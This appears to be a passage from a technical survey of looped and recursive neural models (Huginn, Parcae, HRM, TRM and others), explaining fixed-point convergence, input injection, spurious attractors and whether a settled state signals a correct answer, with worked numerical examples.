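The layers within a loop also keep distinct roles. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, and compared the pattern across layers in each pass with that of an ordinary model. The average correlation was 0.89 for retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro, but −0.24 for Huginn. Retrofitted Llama's high score is unsurprising because it inherited its layers from an ordinary model, but Parcae and Ouro learned in loops from the start, so their scores are more informative.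 If anything in such a model resembles one step of an optimiser, it is a full pass through the loop rather than a single layer.

A few tokens never settle. Some orbit, repeatedly returning to similar states, and others move steadily in one direction. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens across the GSM8K test set did either. A long system prompt describing the assistant's personality raised this to 0.14%, while filler of the same length raised it to only 0.05%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds for this classification by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them.

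### Why the input has to return

The three models that settled all receive the input again in every loop (input injection). Part of the reason is that a contractive block reaches the same fixed point from any starting state, so if the prompt affected only the starting state, every prompt would end in the same place. If each loop instead computes 0.5z + x, where z is the current state and x is the input, the fixed point is 2x, which depends on the input.

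*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) reports a direct test with a language model of 60 million parameters. An ordinary transformer drafts the output state, and a smaller repeated block refines it. Only 12.4% of tokens converged within the allowed number of steps when the draft served just as the starting state, compared with 99.7% when the model added the draft back in at every step. Without that repeated input, training may keep the block from being contractive, because contraction would erase the only information the block has about the text.

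Injection also reduces how much of the old state survives. Blayney and colleagues use a formula from the work on Parcae:

new z = Az + Be + R(z, e)

where e is the representation of the input, A and B are matrices, and R is the nonlinear contribution of the layers. Without injection, the residual connections carry over the whole state, so A is the identity and its spectral radius is 1. With injection, a learned matrix combines the state with the input, and standard initialisation makes the spectral radius of A less than 1 if the state is large. It was still well below 1 in the trained models they measured: 0.48 in retrofitted Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models, and 0.24 in Huginn. They caution that the formula doesn't strictly apply to Huginn, which normalises its state. In the others, what A alone carries over from an old state eventually shrinks by about half with every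 loop.

These numbers can't prove that a model settles, because they leave out R. If A is 0.5 and R adds 0.6z, the state grows by 10% every loop. Conversely, the residual block in the first worked example has A = 1 but still settles, because its F pulls the state towards 3.

The experiments are better evidence. In randomly initialised 12-layer models, injection produced stable fixed points with most arrangements of normalisation, and no arrangement was stable without injection. One arrangement without injection showed the illusion of convergence described earlier, in which a growing state hardly changes direction. A move from (100, 5) to (128, 5), for example, covers 28 units, but the cosine between the two states is 0.9999. Ouro's arrangement was unstable even with injection, so the lack of injection is probably not the only reason it drifts. Blayney and colleagues then trained several versions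 of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model with at most 16 loops, replacing A with a single number, ρ. With ρ = 1 the state kept growing in longer runs and the attention patterns drifted, while with ρ = 0.25 both stayed stable up to 128 loops. Only the treatment of A differed between the versions, so this is good evidence that the carry-over matters.

How the input enters may matter too. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, point out that the carried-over state can have a component along the input. Depending on its sign, this component strengthens or cancels the injected input. They remove it so the input arrives at the same strength in every loop.

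### Tokens that settle at different times

The measurements above mostly cover the text as a whole. Huang and colleagues looked at individual tokens in Huginn, and counted a token as settled once each further loop changed its state by less than 2%. Tokens settled at very different depths, and a later token sometimes settled before an earlier one. The rank correlation between a token's position and its settling depth was only 0.14.

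Exact settling would be more orderly, because a token can't stay perfectly still while an earlier token that affects it is moving. A 2% threshold ignores small effects of this sort. Huang and colleagues prove that the order doesn't affect the final state if the earlier tokens' keys and values converge and the current token's update is contractive for each of them. The current token then reaches the same fixed point whether the earlier tokens move alongside it or are frozen at their final values from the start.

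Another test for settling is to give each token the final keys and values of the earlier tokens from its first loop onwards. When Huang and colleagues did this in a model trained for exactly five loops, with gradients through all five, perplexity rose by 21%. Running 64 loops raised it by over 25%. When they sent gradients back through only the last two loops, the increases were at most 3% and 2%. Training a model to predict well at loop five does not specifically train it to keep its state unchanged at loop six. These tests are indirect, though, because they measure predictions and not states.

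### Starting at the end

The solver in Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's Attractor Model stops when the fixed-point residual is small compared with the state. In the 60-million-parameter version, it took an average of 8.4 steps when it started from the draft and 14.8 when it started from zero.

During training, the draft moved closer to the fixed point, although the model was trained only to predict the next token. The paper calls this equilibrium internalisation. In models with 140 to 770 million parameters, the prediction was best after one step, and the draft without any refinement was already about as good. Parcae, by contrast, kept improving until about eight loops. The number of solver steps also fell to its minimum during training, which supports the claim that the draft was close to the fixed point. An unchanged prediction alone wouldn't show this, because refinement could be altering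 only parts of the state that don't affect the prediction.

Part of their explanation is that the inverse (I − J)⁻¹ in the training gradient becomes badly behaved when the block is close to unstable, which should discourage such blocks. This can't be the whole explanation, because their language models use the one-step approximation, which leaves out the inverse, and the original deep equilibrium models include it but still became harder to solve. The good starting point and the repeated injection of the draft are more likely causes.

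Internalisation also changes inference. If the draft is already at the fixed point, an ordinary transformer has done nearly all the computation in a single pass. The search for a fixed point shaped the weights during training, but the model does little of that searching when it runs.

### Settling on a set of states

Some repeated blocks never settle into a single state, and designers can allow for this. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (Inui, Konishi and Kawahara, 2026) studies models that solve mazes and Sudoku puzzles. In one maze, an existing model's state kept tracing a loop within a bounded region, so the decoded solution depended on when the updates stopped.

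Inui and colleagues replace the fixed point with an invariant measure, a probability distribution over states that the update leaves unchanged. If the state converges to a fixed point, all the probability is on that point. If it ends in a cycle of P states, each of them has probability 1/P. In the first worked example, a step size of 2 makes the state alternate between 0 and 6. The distribution that gives each of these states probability 1/2 is invariant because every update swaps the two.

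Their models decode every state and average the resulting scores, instead of decoding only the last state. Suppose the score is z − 4, a positive score means yes, and the state z alternates between 0 and 6. The score then alternates between −4 and 2, so an answer decoded from only the last state flips with every update. The average score tends to −1, so the averaged answer settles on no even though the state keeps alternating.

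This works only if the share of time that the state spends in each region converges, which Inui and colleagues assume. The limit can also depend on the starting state, as it did for the energy with two valleys. In some settings, models they trained this way reached a fixed point less often than models trained to predict from the final state. That makes sense, because a model that predicts from an average doesn't need its state to stop moving.

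## Does settling mean that the answer is right?

A network whose state has nearly stopped changing may still give the wrong answer. To conclude that the answer is right, we have to infer that the small fixed-point residual means the state is close to a fixed point, that this point is a minimum of the energy and not some other stationary point, that no other minimum is lower, and that the lowest-energy state gives the right answer. Any of these inferences can fail even if the others hold.

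### Two uneven valleys

The earlier energy with two valleys was symmetric. Adding a slope makes one valley deeper than the other:

E(z) = (z² − 1)² + 0.3z

| Stationary point | z | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower minimum | −1.04 | −0.31 |
| Maximum | 0.08 | 1.01 |
| Higher minimum | 0.96 | 0.29 |

Gradient steps of size 0.1 from z = 0.5 go to 0.62, 0.74, 0.85 and 0.91, and end at the higher minimum. Small gradient steps only go downhill, so they can't cross the hump to reach the lower minimum.

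Suppose the network's answer is the sign of its final state. An optimiser that always found the global minimum would answer −1 from any starting point. This run answers +1 because it started on the other side of the hump from that minimum. Its answer is wrong if the right answer is −1, but if the right answer is +1, the run is correct only because it missed the global minimum.

### Nearly still

A state can also move slowly where there is no fixed point. If we increase the slope in the example from 0.3 to 1.6, the valley on the right disappears and the only minimum is at −1.16. The energy is still nearly flat where that valley used to be. A state that starts at 1 slows down as it reaches 0.64, and its next 20 or so moves are all smaller than 0.01. A rule that stops once a move is smaller than 0.01 would stop there and give a positive answer, although the only fixed point is negative.

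The state can also be close to a real fixed point that isn't a minimum. With the original slope, a state that starts at 0.08 is almost exactly on top of the hump between the two valleys. Its first six moves are all smaller than 0.01, so the same rule would accept it. In a state with thousands of numbers, the more common danger is a saddle. The state can come down to a saddle and stay near it for a long time before moving further downhill.

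In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) found such delays in several models that solve puzzles by repeating a block. They gave each model the same puzzle many times and varied only the starting state. On hard puzzles, some runs went almost directly to the solution, while others that started nearby first spent a long time near saddle points. Decoding the states near these saddles gave nearly correct answers, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze routes with a dead end. Stopping a run when it slows down near a saddle could therefore give a plausible but wrong answer.

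They also trained a small looped transformer to solve systems of eight equations in eight unknowns. Each unknown could be 0, 1 or 2, giving 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, runs settled smoothly, but mostly on wrong answers. After about 150,000 training steps, the fixed points at wrong answers became unstable saddles and accuracy suddenly rose, although runs now took more roundabout routes to the solution.

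### Memories that nobody stored

Hopfield networks are the classic example of settling in the wrong state. Their resting states include both the stored patterns and their mirror images. Reversing every unit leaves all the products zᵢzⱼ unchanged, so the energy stays the same. In the earlier example with three units, the stored pattern (1, 1, −1) and its mirror image (−1, −1, 1) both have the lowest possible energy, −3. From (−1, −1, −1), which differs from the stored pattern in two units, the network can settle on the mirror image and so reach the lowest energy without recalling the stored pattern.

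Storing several patterns also creates mixtures of them. Here are three patterns for a network with eight units:

| State | Units | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + + + + + + + + | −20 |
| Pattern B | + + + + − − − − | −20 |
| Pattern C | + + − − + + − − | −20 |
| Mixture | + + + + + + − − | −12 |

Each unit of the mixture takes the value it has in at least two of the three patterns. Nobody stored this state, but flipping any single unit would raise the network's energy, so a network that reaches it stays there. The mixture differs from each stored pattern in two units.

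In this small example, the stored patterns at least have lower energy than the mixture. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated in the 1980s that in very large networks with random patterns, the stored patterns have the lowest energy up to about 0.05 patterns per unit. Between 0.05 and the capacity limit of about 0.138, the network can still recall a pattern from a slightly damaged copy, but states that resemble none of the patterns have lower energy. In that range, recall works because the network stops at a local minimum, and an optimiser that found the lowest-energy state would fail to recall the pattern.

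### Tokens that all agree

The state that minimises attention's energy can be useless for almost any task. For example, Yang and colleagues' attention update lowers an energy that reaches its minimum when all the tokens are at the same point.

Suppose there are four tokens, at 0, 1, 5 and 6, and each moves to a weighted average of all four, with weights exp(−½ × distance²). After two updates, the first two tokens have met at about 0.5 and the other two at about 5.5, and the energy has fallen from −6.4 to −8. If the pairs stand for two topics, the network has now grouped the tokens correctly. Each pair then moves toward the other by only about 0.00002 per update, so the state appears to have settled. But after nearly 6,000 updates the pairs merge, and the energy falls to its minimum of −16, where the two groups can no longer be told apart.

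Geshkovski and colleagues proved in 2023 that something similar happens in a simplified transformer, where tokens move on a sphere and the same attention layer acts on them forever. Under certain conditions, the tokens gather into a single cluster from almost any starting arrangement. On the way, they can form several clusters that last for a very long time. Any useful computation has to happen before the model reaches equilibrium. The proof shows that running an attention model to equilibrium can destroy the information that made its earlier states useful. It doesn't show that the tokens of a real language model would merge if it had more layers, because the simplified transformer has no MLP layers and its weights don't vary with depth.

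### One fixed point, and still wrong

A contractive block always settles at its only fixed point, but that point can be the wrong answer. For example, the block 0.5z + x always settles at 2x, which is wrong if the task is to triple x.

Training can correct an error like this only if the repeated block receives the information it needs. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (Panwar, Singh and Bansal, 2026) describes a system in which a language model with fixed weights encodes a question once and a small repeated block then refines the answer. If the block has a single fixed point, that point depends only on the encoding. So if two questions have the same encoding but different answers, the system gets at least one of them wrong, however long the block runs.

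Panwar and colleagues nevertheless treat stability as a sign of sound reasoning. They report that their model's states stabilise on all five tests. The model scored 97.6% and 98.6% on two tests of rule-based logic, but only 53% to 56% on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Despite these low scores, they argue that the stable states show the model was reasoning rather than guessing. If the states stabilise whether the model scores 98% or 53%, their stability doesn't show whether its answers are right.

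### A model trained as if it had settled

The most detailed evidence about wrong fixed points comes from the hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), which *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced. HRM has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 puzzles per task. It solved 55% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, while the language models in the paper's comparison solved none.

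HRM has a fast module and a slow one. The fast module updates its state twice, then the slow module updates once, and this cycle runs twice. These six updates make up one segment. The model runs up to 16 segments, and a complete answer can be decoded after each one.

During training, the model receives feedback on its answer after every segment. To save memory, the training gradient includes only the last update of each module and treats everything before it as constant. This is the one-term approximation from deep equilibrium models, and it makes sense only near a fixed point. Wang and colleagues derive it for an "idealized" HRM, whose fast module settles within each cycle and whose slow state also has a fixed point. Ren and Liu explain that, in practice, this should mean the model's state stops changing once it has found the right answer.

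This assumption is in some tension with the design. Wang and colleagues wanted the state to converge slowly, because any updates after a network settles are wasted. Each update of the slow module therefore gives the fast module a new point to settle at.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, doubts that HRM is near a fixed point when the approximation is applied. Wang and colleagues illustrate convergence with a version that runs many more updates than the one in their experiments, and even in that version the residual of the slow state stays well above zero. Jolicoeur-Martineau's tiny recursive model (TRM) has a single small network, and its training gradient covers a full round of updates. Replacing the one-term approximation with this gradient raised TRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 56.5% to 87.4%. A model of this kind can therefore learn without the fixed-point assumption,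 which may have held HRM back.

### Too easy to solve

Ren and Liu tested whether HRM keeps a right answer once it has found one. On puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, later segments left the right answer unchanged. They then made very easy puzzles by hiding one row or a single cell of a complete grid. On these, the model was stable only about 75% of the time. It often found the solution within a few segments and then replaced it with a wrong answer. In rarer cases it never found the solution, even with only one cell to fill in.

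Their explanation is that HRM gets too little training in leaving a correct answer unchanged. All its training puzzles are hard, and the feedback after each segment compares the answer with the full solution, as if one segment should solve the whole puzzle. A segment starts from a nearly finished grid only when an earlier segment has produced one, which rarely happens until late in training.

To fix this, they added an easier copy of every training puzzle, with some of the hidden digits filled in. They call this data mixing. It eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. So whether a right answer is a fixed point depends on the training data as well as the architecture, and a model that is stable on one kind of puzzle may not be stable on another.

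### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

On a typical hard puzzle, HRM's loss drops quickly at first and then stays flat for many segments. After that, it either falls to zero within a segment or two or never reaches zero. This pattern doesn't show in the average loss over all the test puzzles, which falls smoothly from segment to segment, as it would under gradual refinement.

Sudden jumps can produce a smooth average. Suppose every puzzle has a loss of 1 until the model solves it and 0 afterwards, and the model solves a tenth of the unsolved puzzles in each segment. The average loss then goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, although no single puzzle has a loss between 0 and 1. The smooth improvement that Belrose and colleagues found with the tuned lens could hide similar jumps, since it is an average over many tokens.

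Ren and Liu projected the hidden states onto two dimensions and sorted the trajectories by eye into four kinds:

| Kind | What the state does | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution in the first few segments | Right |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers near one point, then suddenly leaps to the solution | Right |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Converges to a fixed point | Wrong |

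The non-trivial failures end at spurious fixed points. A small residual would not reveal the problem, because the state really has settled.

Other models also settle on wrong answers. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) trains its model so that the right answer persists under repeated updates, but on a few new Sudokus the model still settles on an incorrect grid. *Resample the Answer* (2026) reports something similar for TRM, where some regions of the state space decode to wrong grids and the updates don't lead out of them.

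### Rival attractors

Ren and Liu took one puzzle that HRM eventually solved and mapped the area around the solution and the point where the state had lingered. They started the model from many states in a plane through this area and recorded where each went. States closer to the solution reached it in one or two segments. States closer to the other point moved towards it and stayed there for a long and variable number of segments, sometimes permanently. A clear boundary separated the two groups, much like the hump between the two valleys in the worked example.

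HRM's updates involve no randomness, so a run that entered the wrong point's basin, the region from which every path converges to that point, could never leave. If a run lingers near the wrong point and then escapes, the point must either be unstable in some direction or have a basin that the run only passed close to. Ren and Liu call both points attractors, which can't be quite right for such a run. Saddles, which Lai and colleagues describe in related models but not in HRM itself, would explain the long delay and sudden exit. The runs that never escape may have found true attractors, or they may just have needed more segments to get out.

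Ren and Liu also checked their candidate energy, the count of surplus digits. On the same plane, the wrong point appears to be a shallow local minimum of this count, which rises slightly along the straight line to the solution before dropping to zero. This helps to explain why the model would get stuck, but Ren and Liu seem right to be cautious about treating the count as HRM's objective. The count is computed from whole digits, so it stays constant as the hidden state moves and changes abruptly when a digit changes. It therefore has no slope for a gradient step to follow, though a smoother version might have one. A minimum on the plane can also be a saddle in the full space, because there may be downhill directions outside the plane. When the model does escape, it either crosses the ridge, which small downhill steps couldn't do, or goes around it, in which case the point wasn't a true local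 minimum.

### More attempts

If the starting point determines where a run ends up, running the model several times from different starting points should help. Adding noise directly to the hidden state usually made HRM unstable, so Ren and Liu varied two other things.

First, Ren and Liu made nine relabelled versions of each puzzle. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku, for example, gives an equivalent puzzle, and swapping them back in its solution solves the original. HRM has a separate learned vector for each digit, so it processes a relabelled puzzle as a new one. Second, they used ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved about 1,000 steps apart in the second half of training. In both cases, they discarded the runs in which the model's halting mechanism never signalled that it was done, and took a vote among the rest.

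| Runs | Without data mixing | With data mixing |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled puzzles | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

A vote can find the solution even when most runs fail. If three runs out of ten reach the solution and the other seven each stop on a different wrong grid, the solution still gets the most votes. The halting mechanism also helps, because it is trained to predict whether the current answer is correct. The improvement therefore comes partly from this prediction and from agreement between runs, both of which are different from settling.

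Data mixing adds 4.9 percentage points to a single run but 11.5 when combined with both kinds of repetition. One likely reason is that extra attempts help more when the model keeps the right answers it finds.

On a set of large mazes, the same methods raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%, but nearly all of the gain came from using several checkpoints, which reached 92.1% on their own. HRM usually found the route within the first few segments or not at all. Spurious fixed points were rare on this task, and most failures involved a state that kept changing. So HRM can fail by leaving a right answer as well as by settling on a wrong one, depending on the task.

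### Is it guessing?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM appears to be "guessing" instead of "reasoning". They point out that most segments make no visible progress, that the solution arrives suddenly, and that more attempts help a lot.

The way HRM learns makes this plausible. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) compares it to training an image generator to turn a noisy picture into a clean one in a single step. Each segment learns to map whatever state it receives directly to the complete answer. We would expect a model trained this way to attempt the whole puzzle repeatedly rather than fill in one cell after another.

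But "guessing" suggests too little skill. A Sudoku with 55 empty cells has more than 10⁵² possible fillings, so blind guesses would almost never succeed. If HRM is guessing, its guesses must already satisfy most of the constraints. The segments also aren't independent attempts, because in the map of the rival points, the starting state largely determined whether the model would find the solution in the next segment or two. Methods other than guessing benefit from more attempts too. Many conventional search algorithms restart from new random points because they also get stuck in local minima.

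Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They describe HRM as performing "constraint-aware iterative refinement". On Sudoku, setting the slow state to zero at the first segment reduced the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points, and doing so at the last segment reduced it by 26 points. Freezing the slow state after the first segment reduced the share by 9.1 points, and freezing it later reduced it by less. They conclude that the slow state holds a solution that gradually improves.

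These are again averages over many puzzles, so they can't rule out sudden jumps. Freezing the state early would also prevent more of these jumps than freezing it late. The evidence that HRM takes the puzzle's constraints into account is weaker still. Rodrigues and Kang could read rule violations from the hidden states with about 90% accuracy, but removing the directions that carried this information harmed performance no more than removing random ones. Their experiments do show that the slow state carries puzzle-specific information from one segment to the next, because replacing it with the state from a different puzzle shifted the output towards that puzzle's digits.

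A wrong answer from TRM may also mean that the model hasn't finished computing. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, ran two versions of TRM on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% in one version and from 74.4% to 91.9% in the other, so more than two-thirds of the apparent failures were unfinished runs.

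The solutions came suddenly here too. In 99.3% of the first version's late solutions, the part of the state that holds the answer changed more at the solving step than at any earlier step. The state then changed much less. Of the 875 puzzles this version solved, 859 stayed solved, and the other 16 were correct again by the end. On the puzzles it never solved, the state usually kept changing a lot. For these models and puzzles, then, settling was a fairly good sign that the answer was right.

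This seems to conflict with *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, a 2026 study in which failed TRM runs get stuck at stable attractors with high loss. The two studies may have looked at different things, since the loss depends only on the decoded answer and can stay flat while the hidden state keeps moving. Different copies of the model could also behave differently. Even 512 steps can't show whether a state that is still moving would eventually have settled.

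The late solutions appeared at times much like those that guessing would produce. Counting from step 16, a quarter of them appeared within 17 steps, half within 46 and three-quarters within 114. If every step had the same chance of success and the median was 46, the quarter and three-quarter marks would be about 19 and 92. Differences in difficulty between puzzles would explain the longer tail. But a deterministic process can produce the same pattern. Lai and colleagues found that TRM and similar models behave chaotically before they settle, so tiny differences in the starting state lead to very different routes. Waiting times in such systems often follow roughly the same distribution as those for repeated random attempts.

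"Search" is therefore probably a better word than "guessing", as long as it doesn't imply a plan. The model moves from one nearly correct grid to another, and each grid depends on the last. It seems to lack a reliable way to detect a dead end, so the updates that hold it at a solution can also hold it at a grid with two 7s in the same row.

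## What makes settling a better sign of a right answer?

Ren and Liu got the hierarchical reasoning model to keep its right answers on easy puzzles by changing its training data. How well settling indicates a right answer therefore depends partly on how the model was trained. Two studies from 2022 had already suggested this with older networks, and several groups built on the idea in 2026.

### Running longer than useful

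In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) used mazes of 9 by 9 cells to train networks that repeat one block, then repeated the block more times on bigger mazes. Earlier networks of this kind had managed 13 by 13 mazes, but with many more repetitions their outputs deteriorated, and they could lose solutions they had already found. Bansal and colleagues call this overthinking.

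Bansal and colleagues made two changes to address this. First, the block receives the original maze again at every repetition, as in the looped models with input injection, so accumulated errors can't erase the maze. Second, they varied the number of repetitions during training, because a network that always runs for 30 might learn behaviour that works only at the 30th. They ran the block a random number of times without training it, treated the result as a new starting state, and trained the network to reach the solution after another random number of repetitions. Since counting repetitions no longer helps, the network has to learn to improve whatever partial answer it receives.

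With both changes, networks trained on 9 by 9 mazes could solve mazes of 59 by 59 and 201 by 201. In another task, the network had to report, for each position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far was odd. Networks trained on 32-bit strings with at most 30 repetitions could handle 512 bits, while earlier networks had reached 48. Bansal and colleagues describe the new networks as converging to a fixed point over thousands of repetitions.

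*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) studies a related property, path independence. A model is path independent if, given enough steps, it reaches the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. The more path independent models did better on problems harder than those in training, which need more steps. Promoting path independence improved results on these problems and penalising it made them worse, which is stronger evidence that path independence helps than the correlation alone.

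Anil and colleagues also found that path independence on an individual new problem correlated strongly with accuracy, but they report this only for models that already did well on familiar problems. The restriction makes sense because a model can be perfectly path independent and always wrong, like the earlier block that doubled x when the task was to triple it. Path independence means that only one resting state per problem has to be correct, but it doesn't ensure that training makes that state correct.

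### Training right answers to attract

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, apply this idea to TRM, the tiny recursive model. TRM normally starts every run from the same state. Huang and colleagues draw a random starting state for each training run, so the model has to learn to reach the same answer from many places. They also add a little noise to each update:

new z = z + 0.95(f(z, x) − z) + 0.01ε

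where ε is a vector of random numbers. The noise is meant to help the state escape from wrong attractors during training.

On Sudoku-Extreme, accuracy rises from 2.6% for a feedforward network to 99.8%. Most of that rise has other causes:

| Cumulative change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 42 separate blocks | 2.6% |
| 2 blocks, repeated 21 times | 32.6% |
| 16 times as many steps, with weight updates along the way | 74.7% |
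| Fast and slow states, and learned halting | 84.8% |
| Random starts and noise | 86.4% |
| 4 times as many steps at inference | 93.0% |
| 128 runs per puzzle | 99.8% |

The feedforward network solved 93.8% of its training puzzles, so its problem was generalising to new ones. Random starts and noise, the two changes designed to shape the attractors, added only 1.6 points. They helped much more on mazes with a unique shortest path, raising accuracy from 44.9% to 82.2%. But in *Flow Reasoning Models*, Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026) trained their own small TRM on the same mazes and got 77.9%, so the 44.9% baseline may be unusually low.

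The training schedule also seems to shape the attractors, and it made a bigger difference on Sudoku. In the third row of the table, the model runs for one segment, updates its weights using the error in its answer, and continues from the same state. When Huang and colleagues instead collected the errors from the whole run and updated the weights once at the end, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 47.1%. They argue that updating during the run trains the weights on states that the current model reaches. With a single update at the end, accuracy was higher when they required the right answer only at the last five of 16 steps (57.5%) than at all 16 (47.1%). The state had nearly stopped changing by the last five steps, and requiring the right answer earlier penalises the model for intermediate states.

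Huang and colleagues also work out when a small fixed-point residual guarantees a right answer. Suppose the state is near a fixed point that decodes correctly, and the block shrinks distances there by a factor L below 1. The state then decodes correctly too if

residual < (1 − L)γ/G

where γ is the smallest lead in score that the right answer has over its rivals at the fixed point, and G limits how fast that lead can change as the state moves.

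In the first worked example, L is 0.5 and the fixed point is 3. If the network answers yes whenever z is above 2, we can take z − 2 as the lead, so γ and G are both 1. Any residual below 0.5 then guarantees a yes, even if the right answer is no. A small residual therefore guarantees a right answer only if the fixed point gives the right answer, and a user of the model doesn't know whether it does.

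Whether small residuals go with right answers has to be tested for each trained model. Huang and colleagues ran their models several times per puzzle and compared taking the majority answer with taking the answer from the run with the smallest residual over its last three steps. In models trained with their method, choosing by smallest residual did at least about as well as the majority vote. In the original TRM it could do worse, because some runs converged on wrong answers.

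### When the residual predicts correctness

Helbling and colleagues measured this relationship directly. Their model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a finished grid. At every step it outputs a probability for each digit in each cell. It receives its previous probabilities as an input, which lets it revise them. This feedback is called self-conditioning.

In ordinary training, the previous prediction comes from a single pass over a mixture of noise and the true solution. At inference, it comes from many rounds of the model's own predictions, so it can contain mistakes that were rare in training. The model can then treat a confident mistake as evidence and become more confident in it. Helbling and colleagues' remedy, Fixed-Point Forcing, replaces the single pass in about half of the training cases with a run of the loop used at inference. The training target stays the same,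 and no gradients pass through the extra steps.

They then measured how well the residual separates right grids from wrong ones, using AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a smaller residual than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers have residuals of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.5. The right answer has the smaller residual in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

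On Sudoku-Extreme, the AUROC was 0.50 with ordinary self-conditioning and 1.00 with Fixed-Point Forcing. The ordinary model's predictions changed less and less while their error against the true solution grew. Fixed-Point Forcing raised the share of puzzles solved from 32.6% to 99.2%. On Zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues, the share rose from 36.9% to 99.9%. Fixed-Point Forcing was a second training stage that doubled the length of training on both tasks, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

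The perfect AUROC should be read with some caution. Helbling and colleagues tested on 1,000 Sudokus, and a model that solves 99.2% of them leaves only about eight wrong final answers to compare with the right ones. There are more wrong answers earlier in a run, but many come from unfinished runs, which are easy to recognise because the prediction is still changing. The result shows that training can turn the residual from useless to very informative on this task, but Helbling and colleagues say that convergence is not a formal certificate of correctness.

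### Stopping when the state settles

If settling predicts correctness, it can be used to determine when a model should stop. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents a looped transformer that does this without a separately trained halting mechanism. It stops when the residual, relative to the size of the state, falls below 0.1.

Some inputs make the state circle around a fixed point, so the model damps its updates:

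new z = ηf(z, x) + (1 − η)z

The rule shrinks η whenever the residual fails to improve for several steps. Movahedi and colleagues prove that a small enough η makes the state converge to a fixed point from nearby if every eigenvalue of the block's Jacobian at that point has a real part below 1. The rule also stops the loop if η becomes too small. The state then moves little because of the damping, even though the undamped block might still change it a lot.

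The 7-million-parameter model solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme and used more steps on harder puzzles. But delaying the stop by letting η shrink more slowly improved accuracy, so some runs had stopped before reaching their best answer. Movahedi and colleagues also compared two versions of the model with different normalisation. One kept gaining accuracy for almost twice as many steps as the other, yet their typical residuals were similar, so similar residuals don't mean that two models are equally close to the right answer.

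*Reasoning on the Simplex* raises the more basic objection that the state at which this model stops usually isn't a fixed point. In a test on 1,000 Sudokus, the published model solved 89%, but another update would still have changed the state by about 3% at the typical stopping point, and by at least 0.1% in every case. On one puzzle examined in detail, the model stopped after 36 steps, and its residual stayed near 1% when it was run for longer. One pair of eigenvalues had a size of 1.04, so small deviations in those directions grew slowly as the state rotated. An η below about 0.97 would have damped them, but the model had stopped with η at 0.99.

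The model still solved this puzzle, so the objection is more to the explanation than to the model's accuracy. The stopping rule seems to work because small residuals usually accompany right answers in this model. The rule doesn't need to find true fixed points to do this.

*Reasoning on the Simplex* proposes a model whose state is the prediction itself. For each cell, the state holds the probabilities of the nine digits, plus some extra numbers for intermediate results. Each update is continuous and returns valid probabilities, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point whatever the weights are. The residual also becomes easier to interpret. If the leading digit in a cell has a probability of 0.7, the next has 0.2, and no probability changes by more than 0.1 in a step, the leading digit can't change in that step.

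None of this guarantees that the model reaches a fixed point or that the answer there is right. Any assurance comes from training, which uses runs of random length and starts a quarter of them from random probabilities. The model solved 95.1% of Sudoku-Extreme in single runs. Training runs averaged about 32 steps and test runs lasted up to 35,000, and the model still settled on the few wrong grids mentioned earlier.

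### Changing the puzzle

If a run has settled firmly on a wrong answer, more steps won't help. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TRM of a wrong answer with a relative residual of about 0.00000024. That is around 100,000 times smaller than the typical residual at which the Fixed-Point Reasoner stopped, usually with a right answer.

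Shi and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and change its input. Their search finds a cell in which the model's two highest-scoring digits are nearly tied. If the model outputs 4 there and 7 is a close second, the search enters 7 as though it were a clue and runs the model again from the beginning. It ranks results higher if they keep both the original clues and the added digit, and can add further digits to the most promising ones. If this fails, the search runs on equivalent versions of the puzzle, such as rotated or relabelled grids, and translates the answers back.

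An extra clue changes the update, so it can remove a wrong fixed point. Raising the slope did this in the energy with two uneven valleys, where the right-hand minimum and the hump meet at z = 0.58 and disappear when the slope reaches about 1.54. In the wrong Sudoku state above, adding a digit raised the relative residual to 0.225, so the state was no longer close to a fixed point. The next run reached the solution.

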